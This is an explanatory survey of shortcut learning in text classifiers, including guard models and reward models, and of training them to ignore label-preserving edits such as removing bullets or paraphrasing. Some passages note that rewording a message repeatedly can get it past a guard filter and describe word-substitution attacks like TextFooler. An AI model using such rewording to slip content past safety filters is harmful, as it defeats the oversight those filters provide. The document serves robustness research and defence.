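# Training text classifiers to be invariant to label-preserving edits of format and wording

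## Shortcuts, edits and invariance in text classification

A text classifier is a program that takes a piece of text and returns a label from a fixed list. Spam filters are a familiar example. Other classifiers sort news articles by topic, film reviews by sentiment, or messages to a chatbot into harmful and harmless (the last kind is called a guard model). Most classifiers today are neural networks that produce a probability for every label, and the prediction is the label with the highest probability. Below, $f(x)$ stands for the probabilities that a classifier $f$ gives for a text $x$.

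Developers rarely write the rule inside a classifier by hand. They collect texts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with correct labels $y_1, \dots, y_n$, pick a loss function $\ell$ that grows as the probability of the correct label falls, and adjust the network until the average loss over the collection is as small as they can get it:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big)$$

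This is called empirical risk minimisation. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label, so the loss is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one.

The formula contains only outputs and labels, so it does not account for why a feature goes with a label. The network can lower the average loss by detecting a threat that makes a message harmful, or by detecting a phrase that happens to be common in the harmful messages collected for training. The phrase is a shortcut, meaning a feature that predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it. A shortcut may stop predicting the label when the texts come from a different source.

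In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) wrote that minimising training error leads machines into "recklessly absorbing all the correlations found in training data", and they built a small image test to show this. They divided handwritten digits into low (0 to 4) and high (5 to 9), then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape gave the right label only 75% of the time. They coloured each image red or green so that colour matched the label for 80% of the images in one part of the training data and 90% in the other. A network trained in the ordinary way scored 87.4% on the training data but 17.1%, far below guessing, on test images where colour matched the label only 10% of the time.

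The same thing happens with text. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) inserted a class-specific token before common words such as "the" and "of". The token agreed with the label in 70% of one half of the training texts and 90% of the other half, and the association was reversed at test time. Accuracy fell from 81.4% to 11.7% at telling helpful book reviews from unhelpful ones, and from 81.0% to 41.7% at classifying news topics. These drops are good evidence that the classifiers relied on the inserted token. However, the researchers trained only a single layer on top of a frozen DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, and a complete reversal is harsher than most of what a deployed filter will meet, so the results are poor evidence of how much accuracy a real system would lose.

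Shortcuts in text can be much subtler than a planted token. In *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024) sorted them into occurrence (a word, its synonyms, or any word of some category), style (formal or casual, Shakespeare or Hemingway) and concept (a beer review that discusses aroma when the task is to rate how the beer feels in the mouth). They fine-tuned BERT, a 2018 language model, on data with one such association at a time and tested it with the association reversed. On emotion labels, accuracy fell from 91.4% to 20.3% when the shortcut was the word "honestly", and from 73.7% to 18.7% when it was the author's style. The drop was smaller, from 78.8% to 66.4%, when the shortcut was whether a beer review discussed aroma. Larger Llama models of the time were not consistently more robust.

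### A worked example

Suppose a developer is training a guard model, and half of the training texts are harmful. Bullet points appear in 90% of the harmful texts and 10% of the harmless ones, perhaps because the harmful examples came from a chatbot that often writes lists. The wording of a text predicts its label correctly 85% of the time.

Suppose a rule that labels a text harmful if it contains bullets is right on 90% of the training texts, and a rule based on wording is right on 85%. Training favors the bullet rule because it is more accurate. If the association then reverses, so that bullets appear mostly in harmless texts, the bullet rule's accuracy falls to 10%, while the wording rule's stays at 85%.

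A neural network can use both features, but this does not reduce the drop in accuracy. If the two features err independently, the classifier with the lowest cross-entropy adds their contributions to the log-odds of "harmful". The presence or absence of bullets shifts the log-odds by $\ln(0.90/0.10) \approx 2.2$ in one direction or the other, and wording shifts them by $\ln(0.85/0.15) \approx 1.7$. The average loss is about 0.22, against 0.33 for bullets alone and 0.42 for wording alone, so minimizing the loss favors using wording as well. But bullets outweigh wording whenever the two conflict, so every prediction is the same as the bullet rule's, and accuracy again falls from 90% to 10%.

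The usual check won't catch the shortcut either. Developers commonly set aside a fifth of their data, train on the rest and measure accuracy on the held-out fifth. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (2026), which examines fake-news and sarcasm detectors that had picked up on length, points out that such a split cannot detect a shortcut, because the shortcut is equally present in both parts. In the example, the bullet rule also scores 90% on the held-out fifth and looks like the better classifier.

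Editing the texts distinguishes the two rules. Removing a text's bullet markers while leaving every word in place doesn't change whether the text is harmful, so this is a label-preserving edit, meaning one that leaves the correct label for the task unchanged. The wording rule gives the same output on the original and the edited copy. The bullet rule calls every edited copy harmless, so its prediction changes on every text that had bullets, which is half of the collection.

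Invariance requires the output to stay the same when the bullets are removed. This excludes both the bullet rule and the mixed rule, because any weight on bullets changes the probabilities. The best remaining rule is the wording rule. The requirement can also be replaced by a penalty added to the error rate, equal to $\lambda$ times the share of predictions that the edit changes. The total is then $0.10 + 0.50\lambda$ for the bullet rule and 0.15 for the wording rule, so the wording rule has the lower total when $\lambda$ exceeds 0.1.

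In the bullet example, making the classifier invariant lowers its training accuracy by five points. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml, 2019), which studied slightly rotated and shifted images, proved that invariance does not reduce accuracy if, once one knows which set of versions an input belongs to, the particular version carries no further information about the label. The bullet example breaks this condition because wording settles the label only 85% of the time, and in the training data the bullets help predict the rest. If wording settled every label, the bullets would add no information and invariance would not reduce accuracy.

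### Why the data cannot pick the edits

Correlation with the label does not show which features a text classifier should be invariant to. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) uses a toy grammar for restaurant reviews to explain why inference between correlation and invariance fails in both directions. Suppose that reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive label. Replacing "pizza" with another dish leaves the label unchanged, which the causal literature calls counterfactual invariance, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" flips the label.

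Conversely, a feature can affect the label without being correlated with it. Suppose half of the positive reviews and half of the negative reviews use a negated verb, as in "wasn't disappointing". Then neither the verb nor the adjective predicts the label on its own, but changing either one reverses the label. A search for correlated features would miss both, and a classifier should not ignore them.

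Eisenstein concludes that spurious correlations cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the task. That seems right, and it means that whoever chooses the edits must judge which ones preserve the label. This is easy for bullet points in a harmfulness classifier, but people who know the task well will disagree about many other edits.

### Measuring disagreement

One edit is seldom enough. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be a finite set of label-preserving edits, $e(x)$ the edited copy that results from applying edit $e$ to text $x$, and $d$ some measure of how far apart two outputs are. The average disagreement of a classifier is

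$$D_{\text{avg}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} d\big(f(x), f(e(x))\big)\right]$$

and its worst-case disagreement is

$$D_{\text{max}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{e \in \mathcal{E}} d\big(f(x), f(e(x))\big)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ means the average over texts. The first formula averages over the edits of each text. The second keeps only the edit that moves the output furthest.

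The simplest choice of $d$ is 1 if the predicted label changes and 0 if it doesn't. Average disagreement is then the flip rate over edits, and worst-case disagreement is the flip rate over texts, meaning the share of texts that at least one edit can flip. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026), which studies models that take images as well as text, uses both rates, counting individual altered images in one and images that at least one alteration flips in the other. The two rates can differ widely. If there are ten edits and each flips a different 5% of the texts, the flip rate is 5% over edits and 50% over texts. The rate over texts matters when someone can reword a message until it gets past a filter.

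Both measures are zero for exactly the same classifiers, those whose output never changes under the edits. The choice between them therefore matters only for classifiers that are not perfectly invariant, which includes every real classifier.

Counting changed labels is easy to report but awkward to train on. If removing the bullets takes the probability of "harmful" from 0.95 to 0.55, the predicted label has not changed and the count registers nothing. The count also gives an optimiser no slope to follow. Training therefore compares the probabilities, or the raw scores behind them. Yang and colleagues use the squared difference between scores or the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how one probability distribution departs from another, and add the result to the ordinary loss:

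$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big] + \lambda\, D(f)$$

The second term is a consistency penalty, and $D$ can be either the average or the worst case.

The first term has to be there. A classifier that answers "harmless" to everything has zero disagreement under any set of edits:

| Rule | Accuracy in training | Accuracy after reversal | Texts whose label changes when bullets go |
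|---|---|---|---|
| Reads bullets | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Reads wording | 85% | 85% | 0% |
| Always "harmless" | 50% | 50% | 0% |

Arjovsky and colleagues noted that a predictor that uses no features is invariant but of little use. A low flip rate therefore means little unless accuracy is reported with it. Even when both are reported, the classifier may have learned to ignore too much and give the same output after an edit that changes the label.

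A second limit, which is harder to guard against, is that invariance to a set of edits removes only the shortcuts that those edits disturb. Suppose the harmful texts in the example are also longer. Stripping the bullet markers barely changes the length, so a rule based on length survives and passes the test with a disagreement near zero. The edit may also leave traces of the formatting it was meant to remove. A list without its markers is still a series of short lines, and a classifier can detect it from the line breaks.

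### Which shortcut a classifier picks up

A developer cannot write edits to counter every conceivable feature, so it helps to know which features a classifier relies on. Correlations in the training data can only suggest which ones these are. For example, MNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. The word "never" is associated with the contradiction label at an odds ratio of 2.86, but this does not show that a classifier trained on MNLI uses the word.

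*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) used edits to test whether classifiers rely on surface patterns associated with a label. A language model proposed patterns, each written as a short executable test that returns true or false for any text, and statistical checks kept those reliably associated with a label. For the patterns that a classifier also appeared to rely on, a language model rewrote texts to remove the pattern while keeping the meaning, and a second language model checked the result. Reliance was measured by how much the probability of the associated label fell after the edit. Of ten patterns, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa, a close relative with more pretraining, relied on six. One pattern, "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, had an odds ratio of 10.01 in the data, but the test did not show that either model relied on it.

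This is about the most direct evidence of reliance possible, but it has two weaknesses. In an audit of 100 accepted edits, 94 had kept the correct label, so a few of the measured shifts are responses to a real change in the label. A rewrite that removes one pattern often disturbs others, so the measured effect is an upper bound for any single pattern. The method also cannot detect patterns that its true-or-false tests cannot express, and Ravuru and Srivastava list topic and style among these.

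They also ran the first half of the procedure on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of preferred and rejected responses for reward models (models that score responses, for evaluating or training a language model). Many of the patterns they found were length thresholds, counts of list items and counts of formatting marks. They did not test a reward model, so this shows only that the cues are in the data, but it makes the bullet points in the example above plausible.

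A classifier is more likely to rely on a shortcut when the intended feature is hard to detect. Grunenwald and colleagues trained classifiers to tell pairs of professions apart from short biographies in which gender correlated with profession, then tested them with the association reversed. With ordinary training, average accuracy was 28.3% for the five pairs closest in meaning, such as attorney and paralegal, and 58.4% for the five most distant pairs, such as rapper and nurse.

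A 2026 study on LessWrong, a web forum that carries a good deal of AI safety research, ranked text features by setting them against each other in this kind of competition. It used 37 features, each with two values, such as Spanish or English, code or prose, lying or truthful, and capitals or normal case. In the contest between language and code, the training texts are Spanish code in one class and English prose in the other, so either feature alone gives perfect training accuracy and the average loss doesn't favor either one. The test texts are the missing combinations, Spanish prose and English code, for which the two features predict opposite classes. There were 663 usable pairs of features, and each was trained both ways round (Spanish with code, then Spanish with prose), making 1,326 contests. Every contest was run on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open language model, once by fine-tuning the whole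 model and once with a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations.

The score of a contest is the log-odds that the classifier gives to the answer feature $A$ calls for, over the answer feature $B$ calls for, averaged over the two kinds of test text. The author then looked for one number per feature, its strength $s$, such that

$$\text{score}(A, B) \approx s_A - s_B$$

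and found the numbers by least squares. Elo ratings in chess work on the same idea, with one number per player and the difference as the expected margin.

A single strength score per feature is nearly enough to predict which of two features wins. Strengths computed from the other pairs predicted the winner of a held-out pair correctly 92.4% of the time for fine-tuning and 96.5% for probes. The order also has almost no cycles. For fine-tuning, if $A$ beats $B$ and $B$ beats $C$, then $A$ beats $C$ in 98.4% of cases. For a few pairs, however, including sycophancy against hedging, the winner depended on which way round the training data paired the two features. When two features were close in strength, about 40% of the fine-tuning runs used neither and again produced the constant classifier, which gives nearly every input the same label.

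Language and leetspeak (spelling with digits in place of letters), which mark a passage from end to end, rank near the top, while lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (here, going along with a user's false claim) rank near the bottom. In one contest between emotional tone and lying, the author made every sentence of a flatly written passage an outlandish falsehood, but the classifier still went by tone, at odds of roughly 270 to 1. On a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, harmfulness became more competitive under fine-tuning, but the safety features as a group stayed weak. Guard models and lie detectors are built to detect these safety features. If the examples of lying in a training set also differ from the rest in tone or layout, training will probably produce a detector of tone or layout.

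AI agents carried out most of the experiments in this work, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The author thought it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but gave the overall story about an 80% chance of being correct. The biggest worry was the passages, which a language model wrote to order and the author only spot-checked. Another limitation is that a perfect correlation between two features is rare outside the laboratory. The broad ordering of the features deserves more trust than any feature's exact place in it, since the ordering held up fairly well across other models and training methods.

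In a further experiment directly relevant to edits, the author added a third combination to the training texts, labelled by the weaker feature, much as a developer might add harmful texts without the bullets. The classifier then labelled the fourth, unseen combination correctly in 69% of the pairs. The added texts systematically failed to correct the classifier once the gap in strength between the features passed about 12.7 units of log-odds, mostly where the weaker feature was a safety behaviour such as lying. They barely helped against leetspeak.

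## Which edits leave the label unchanged

Whether an edit preserves the label depends on the task and on how the correct label is decided. Removing bullet points doesn't change whether a text is harmful. But if the task is to predict whether a chatbot followed an instruction to answer in bullet points, removing them changes the correct label of every answer that complied.

Every common edit family has a task on which it is safe and another on which it may not be:

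| Edit | Label survives | Label may change |
|---|---|---|
| Case ("STOP CALLING ME" to "stop calling me") | Topic | Toxicity, if raters take capitals for shouting |
| Markup (removing headings and bold) | Detection of AI-written text | Whether a response followed an instruction to use headings |
| Typos ("definately") | Sentiment | Authorship, since habitual misspellings help identify a writer |
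| Synonyms ("kids" to "children") | Sentiment | Formality |
| Paraphrase by a language model | Topic | Detection of AI-written text |
| Tone (enthusiastic to scathing) | Helpfulness of a product review | Sentiment |
| Identity terms ("gay" to "straight") | Sentiment | Toxicity |
| Translation (English to French) | Topic | Formality, since "you" must become "tu" or "vous" |

Whether an edit leaves the label unchanged depends on what the label measures. A paraphrase keeps the meaning but can change an authorship label. Changing the tone of a review reverses its verdict on the product but leaves a helpfulness label unchanged if helpfulness depends only on how well the review describes the product. *Towards Fairness Assessment of Dutch Hate Speech Detection* (2025) used two prompts to have a language model swap the social groups in a sentence. The first requires the swap to be made "while preserving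 the original meaning", which is impossible if taken literally, because a sentence about another group means something else. The second requires the level of toxicity to stay the same, which is the property that matters for the task.

A type of edit can also be safe for most texts but wrong for a few. For example, a one-letter typo turns "I do not recommend this" into "I do now recommend this". *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in language models that triage emergency patients, swapped the patient's name and gender while keeping the clinical details. It excluded 22 case descriptions from the swaps, including pregnancies and prostate complaints, because changing the patient's gender would have made them clinically implausible.

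Changing punctuation can change the label. People who answer hateful posts often quote the words they object to, and *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) found that classifiers wrongly flagged such replies more often when the replies contained quotation marks. Deleting the marks may turn a rebuttal into an assertion of the quoted words, so a hate speech classifier should not be invariant to their removal.

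The right edit for tone is sometimes unclear. Mouli, Zhou and Ribeiro (2022), in *Bias Challenges in Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, imagined product reviews in which 10% of the reviewers are sarcastic. Sincere reviewers who like the product write in a positive tone, but so do sarcastic ones who dislike it. If half of all reviewers like the product, a positive review is sincere 90% of the time. An editor told to reverse the reviewer's opinion will therefore assume sincerity and write a negative copy. But a sarcastic reviewer with the reversed opinion would have written in a neutral tone. Since no editor writes that neutral copy, training doesn't stop the classifier from reacting to neutral tone. Mouli and colleagues recommend giving editors every likely context instead of letting them guess one.

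### Three ways to fix the correct label

The simplest way to decide a label is to ask people. A comment is then toxic if raters find it toxic, and an edit preserves the label if they would give the edited copy the same verdict. Alternatively, someone writes a definition, and annotators apply it whether or not they agree with it. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) calls these approaches descriptive and prescriptive, and advises dataset creators to aim for one or the other. Some datasets mix them. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Perot and colleagues, 2018) used 160,000 Wikipedia comments that raters had labelled under a written definition of toxicity. Part of that definition is that the comment is likely to make the reader leave the discussion, so whether capitals make a comment toxic still depends partly on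 how readers react.

A label can also record the process that produced the text, as in authorship attribution and the detection of AI-written text. The words alone don't determine such a label, since a person and a chatbot could produce the same sentence. A change of wording that preserves the label when the author makes it therefore changes the label when a language model makes it.

The three approaches can disagree about a single edit. Suppose a student writes an essay and asks a language model to polish the prose. Raters who read both versions may judge that a person wrote each. The label also stays "human" under the university's written definition, which might count an essay as AI-written only if a model supplied the argument. But *MELD* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector that treats polishing as one of six kinds of AI writing, so the label changes. Making that detector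 invariant to a language model's paraphrases would train it to miss texts it is meant to detect.

Reformatting a text doesn't change its author, whereas an AI rewrite does. Li and colleagues compared the effects of these edits on 400 pairs, each containing a scientific passage by a human and an AI rewrite of it, with every text laid out in eight formats. For ModernBERT-Detect, another open detector, the median change in score was 1.64 for rewriting and 1.87 for reformatting, so reformatting changed the score more than a change of author did. For MELD, with its formatting cleanup step switched off, the corresponding changes were 10.27 and 0.32. The detectors score on different scales, so only the ratios are comparable.

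Raters' labels and a written definition can also conflict within one benchmark. HateCheck, a suite of test sentences for hate speech classifiers, includes 421 templates with a slot for one of seven groups, and each template has the same label for all seven. The benchmark's written definition of hate speech omits one of these groups, immigrants. Replacing "Muslims" with "immigrants" in a hateful template therefore preserves the benchmark's label but changes the label that the definition, read strictly, would give. Wang and Song (2026) added the definition to the prompts of four language models in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, and one model stopped classifying hateful sentences about immigrants as hate speech. Its answers count as errors under the benchmark's labels, although they follow the definition in the prompt.

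### Asymmetric counterfactuals in toxicity

Swapping "gay" for "straight" preserves the toxicity label in some sentences but not in others. Garg and colleagues report that one classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" a 2% probability. Neither sentence is toxic, so the classifier should be invariant to this swap. But "That's so gay" is arguably toxic and "That's so straight" is not, because internet users often use "gay" as an insult and don't use "straight" that way. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. Requiring equal outputs on them can harm the more vulnerable group, because the classifier may stop detecting the insult.

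Whether swapping one group term for another preserves the label depends on the task. *Improving Counterfactual Generation for Fair Hate Speech Detection* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2021) points out that group terms play no special role in sentiment analysis but carry key information in hate speech. Its example is a post that uses an obscenity and tells Mexicans to go back to their countries. Replacing "Mexicans" with "Hispanics" keeps the hate speech label, but replacing it with "women" changes the label.

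As a rule of thumb, Garg and colleagues proposed requiring equal outputs only when the original comment is non-toxic. This helps when, for example, a stereotype is insulting about one group and harmless about 49 others. Swapping the group in a harmless version preserves the label in 48 of 49 cases, but swapping it in the insulting version never does.

The rule also discards valid swaps. "I hate" followed by the name of a group is hateful whichever group it is, but a requirement limited to non-toxic comments doesn't train a classifier to treat those sentences alike. Wang and Song found such errors in current language models. They used the 325 hateful HateCheck templates that exist for all seven groups, and compared the rate at which a model missed statements about one group with its average rate for the same statements about the other six. All four models had a balanced accuracy (the average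 of the accuracies on hateful and non-hateful texts) above 0.95, but one missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and another 4.4 points more often. One of the missed statements was "I really can't stand women like you." The model with the larger gap missed 30 templates when they were about women. For 22 of these, the model wrote that the statement didn't target women as a group or treated it as a personal matter, but cited protected status when the same statement was about another group. The comparison assumes that the shared label is right for every group, which is plausible for plain expressions of hatred like these.

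Some identity terms have no counterpart to swap in. Of HateCheck's other templates, 81 cover slurs that a group has reclaimed, and only some groups have such slurs. Wang and Song traced most of the apparent differences in false alarms between groups to these 81 templates.

Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues tried to select valid swaps automatically. They computed the probability $P$ that GPT-2, a 2019 language model, assigns to each sentence, and accepted a swap from $x$ to $x'$ only if

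$$P(x') \ge P(x)$$

The filter is based on the idea that a stereotype about one group becomes a less likely sentence when it names another group. When annotators chose which of two swaps better preserved the sentence's hatefulness and likelihood, they agreed with the filter 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The annotators also wrote the paper, so independent annotators might agree with the filter less often.

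Another weakness of the inequality is that it works in only one direction. "That's so gay" is presumably the more likely of Garg's two sentences, so the filter rejects a swap from "gay" to "straight". But if the training data contain "That's so straight", the filter accepts the swap to "gay" and pairs the same two sentences.

### Preserving only the ranking

Putting two emails into lower case makes both less formal, but the more formal of the two will usually still be the more formal. The edit changes how formal each text is and preserves their ranking. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, mainly used this weaker demand to test reward models. They noted that wrapping a response in quotation marks keeps its meaning but arguably worsens its style, so a lower score would be justified. If the marks go around both responses, the better one should still win:

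$$r(x, y_w) > r(x, y_l) \iff r(\tilde x, \tilde y_w) > r(\tilde x, \tilde y_l)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the better response, $y_l$ is the worse one, and a tilde marks an edited copy.

The weaker demand, that an edit preserve the ranking of two texts, is safer when the edit may change quality but should affect both texts about equally, and when only comparisons matter, as in picking the best of several responses. It is not enough for a guard model that compares a single score with a threshold. If an edit lowers the scores of a harmful and a harmless text by the same amount, their ranking stays the same, but the harmful text's score may fall below the threshold and let it pass the filter.

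A test that checks only whether a reward model ranks two responses in the same order after both are edited permits some shortcuts that a test for equal scores would exclude. For example, a model that deducts three points for quotation marks passes when both responses have them, because the deductions cancel. It may still score a poor response without quotation marks above a good one with them.

A developer also can't assume that an edit preserves the ranking of two responses. If one response was better only because of its clear headings, stripping the markup from both leaves a tie. Wu and colleagues used another edit that adds the comment "# bad" to every line of a correct program and "# good" to every line of an incorrect one. Both programs run exactly as before, so the ranking stays the same if only correctness counts, but someone who also values readable code could reasonably disagree.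 Wu and colleagues also tested a milder version, with "# bad" in both programs.

### Permitted edits and relevant variables

*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) argues that invariance is a better guide to truth than probability, drawing on a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen (1989). Under this principle, once someone has identified the features that matter to a problem, the permitted transformations are those that leave the problem essentially the same, and any solution must depend only on those features. Choosing the permitted transformations therefore amounts to choosing which features matter.

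For a text classifier this takes only a few lines to show. Put two texts in the same group if permitted edits can turn one into the other, in one step or several, and let $\varphi(x)$ be the group that contains $x$. An invariant classifier gives one output per group, so for some function $h$

$$f(x) = h(\varphi(x))$$

Conversely, a developer can start with the relevant variables $\varphi$ and permit exactly the edits $e$ that leave them unchanged, so that $\varphi(e(x)) = \varphi(x)$. If the only permitted edit is removing bullet markers, $\varphi(x)$ is effectively the text without those markers.

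A classifier that is invariant to single edits is also invariant to sequences of them, so small changes in meaning can add up. For example, a thesaurus may list "cheap" as a synonym for "inexpensive" and "shoddy" as a synonym for "cheap". A sentiment classifier that is strictly invariant to both substitutions must give "an inexpensive bag" and "a shoddy bag" the same output. With enough loose synonyms, substitutions connect praise to complaints, and the classifier can be invariant to all of them only if it gives every input the same output.

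The equivalence can also make the approach look circular. If choosing the edits means choosing what the label depends on, the developer seems to need to know in advance what the classifier was supposed to learn. Lopez-Paz accepts that the criterion is incomplete until someone specifies the permitted transformations, and draws on two other philosophers to answer the objection. Robert Nozick held that scientists discover facts and permitted transformations together, step by step, using each to correct the other. James Woodward held that invariance is always relative, so anyone who claims it has to name the changes under which it holds.

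A more direct reply is that knowing only some of the label-preserving edits is still useful. Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe every text. There are then 1,024 kinds of text, and $2^{1024}$ rules for sorting them into harmful and harmless. Declaring one feature irrelevant, say the presence of bullets, merges the kinds into 512 pairs and leaves $2^{512}$ rules. That excludes all but a minute fraction of the possible rules, but the classifier must still learn from the labels what makes a text harmful. The requirement becomes circular only if the developer permits every label-preserving edit. The texts would then form just two groups, harmful and harmless, and one labelled example from each would determine the label of every text.

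This answers the circularity objection, but it assumes that the partial knowledge is correct. Nozick's process of mutual correction needs evidence from outside the list of edits. If a developer wrongly decides that quotation marks are irrelevant to hate speech and trains the classifier to ignore them, the flip rate will be low and won't reveal the mistake. Someone has to label the edited copies again to find it.

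### Inferring the permitted edits from data

Mouli and Ribeiro (2021), in *Neural Networks for Learning Counterfactual G-Invariances from Single Environments*, try to use the training data to determine which transformations matter. They start from a list of known transformations and require the classifier to be invariant to each one unless the training data contradict that invariance. Turning a handwritten 6 upside down produces a 9, so a training set with both digits contradicts invariance to half-turns. If the task were only to tell 0 from 1, nothing would contradict it, and the classifier would have to be invariant to half-turns even if every training image were upright. Ordinary training on those upright images would leave the output on upside-down images undetermined.

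Mouli and Ribeiro (2022), in *Asymmetry Learning for Counterfactually-Invariant Classification in OOD Tasks*, search for the simplest causal model that connects the label to the transformations associated with changes in it. The method is called asymmetry learning because it looks for evidence that the classifier must break a symmetry to predict the label.

Someone still has to supply the list of transformations, and the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) makes the same point about asymmetry learning. In the 2021 theory, the transformations must also be linear operations that the learner can undo, such as rotating an image or reordering a sequence. Paraphrasing doesn't meet this requirement, since many originals can lead to the same paraphrase. Mouli and Ribeiro tested their methods on sequences, images and two physics tasks, so the results provide little evidence about ordinary prose.

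They also assume that whoever collected the data sought variety in the features that matter to the task, so they take a lack of variation in a feature as evidence that it is irrelevant. This is reasonable for photographs, which are mostly upright, but less safe for text. If a forum converts every comment to lower case before raters see it, the method will treat capitals as irrelevant to toxicity, even though raters might well have judged comments written in capitals to be more toxic.

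The 2021 theory assumes that irrelevant transformations occur independently of relevant ones, and this is its most damaging assumption when it is applied to shortcuts. In the guard-model example, bullets are correlated with the harmful label, so the training data appear to contradict invariance to bullets, and the method would keep the shortcut. The method cannot discover that a feature closely correlated with the label is irrelevant, though it can extend invariance to features that hardly varied in training.

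## Producing edited texts and checking their labels

After a developer decides which edits preserve the label, software has to apply them to thousands of texts, and it makes errors in some of the copies. Most methods aim to preserve meaning, but an edit that does so can still change the label. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) note that changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps a passage's meaning but changes its label if the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English. Conversely, replacing "France" with "Peru" in "What is the capital of France?" changes the meaning but not the label if the task is to sort questions by the kind of answer they ask for.

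### Four ways to make a copy

Fixed rules are the most predictable method. A rule might delete every bullet marker or put a text into capitals. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) provides a catalogue of 68 edits, most of them rules that always produce the same output from the same text and settings. A developer can read such a rule and work out what it does, but its mistakes are systematic. For example, a rule that strips accents turns every "exposé" into "expose". Rules can also interact. In Tran's catalogue, capitalising each word of "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", while the reverse order gives a different result. Checking the finished copy is therefore safer than checking each rule separately.

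Word substitution replaces words with entries from a thesaurus, or with words whose embeddings are close. (An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or text, and similar texts get similar numbers.) EDA (Easy Data Augmentation) combines synonym replacement with random insertions, swaps and deletions, and a random deletion can reverse a sentence's meaning by removing the word "not". TextFooler, an attack from 2019, keeps substituting words until the classifier's prediction changes. Morris and colleagues found that it had turned a film review's "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The prediction changed from positive to negative, which is arguably the correct label for the edited text. A search for edits that change a prediction tends to find edits that change the true label, because a good classifier changes its prediction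 when the true label changes.

Back-translation translates a text into another language and back, for example from English to German to English. The result is usually fluent, but it can lose whatever the middle language doesn't express. Turkish has one pronoun for both "he" and "she", so translating through Turkish can change a person's gender. Tran notes that more distant languages cause more drift.

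A language model can restructure a whole passage or change its tone on request. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) used the instruction "Rephrase the following sentence while preserving its original meaning and tone" to make paraphrases for training guard models. *Transplant Then Regenerate* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) did not try to preserve the meaning. It had a language model write one sentence to go before the original and one to go after it, then a new middle sentence with the same label. The new sentences vary much more than paraphrases do, but comparing their meaning with the original's can't show whether the label is still correct.

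### Variety against correct labels

More varied copies are not necessarily better training data. Inoshita (2026), in *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*, compared 11 ways of adding texts to a training set, on seven datasets with five random seeds each. Every method added about one text for each of 5,000 originals, and the classifier was DistilBERT. On the balanced datasets the choice of method made almost no difference. It mattered most on a dataset with 28 emotions, some of them very rare:

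| Added texts | Macro F1 (0 to 1, all classes weighted equally) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.182 |
| Paraphrases by Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 |
| Originals with random punctuation inserted | 0.284 |
| Real training texts from the same class, repeated | 0.292 |

Inoshita's explanation is that language models sometimes write texts that don't fit the label, whereas repeating a text doesn't make its label less accurate. This is plausible, but nobody relabelled the copies to confirm it. The paraphrases also lengthened short texts and shortened long ones, so a developer who paraphrased only the harmful half of a training set would create a new shortcut based on length. The choice of language model mattered too. For the most elaborate generation method, replacing Llama with the newer Qwen3-8B raised the score on the same dataset from 0.229 to 0.281.

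The title also overstates the case against diversity. Scores had almost no relation to the share of added texts that were unique, but they rose with the breadth of the vocabulary (a correlation of 0.51 within datasets). Repeating real texts works well for accuracy, which the benchmark measures, but it can't train a classifier to ignore edits because the repeated texts contain none.

### Similarity scores

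The cheapest check compares the embedding $u$ of the original with the embedding $v$ of the copy. It keeps the copy if the cosine of the angle between them reaches some threshold $\tau$:

$$\frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert} \ge \tau$$

Embedding similarity is least reliable as a check on small edits that reverse meaning. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) points out that it mainly reflects topic, which "The horse is white" and "The horse is not white" share. In a worked example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), adding "very well" to a long sentence about grant funding gave a similarity of 0.96, but negating one of the sentences gave 0.98, so no threshold can accept the first edit and reject the second. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists other small edits that change meaning, including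 swapping subject and object and attaching a modifier to a different noun.

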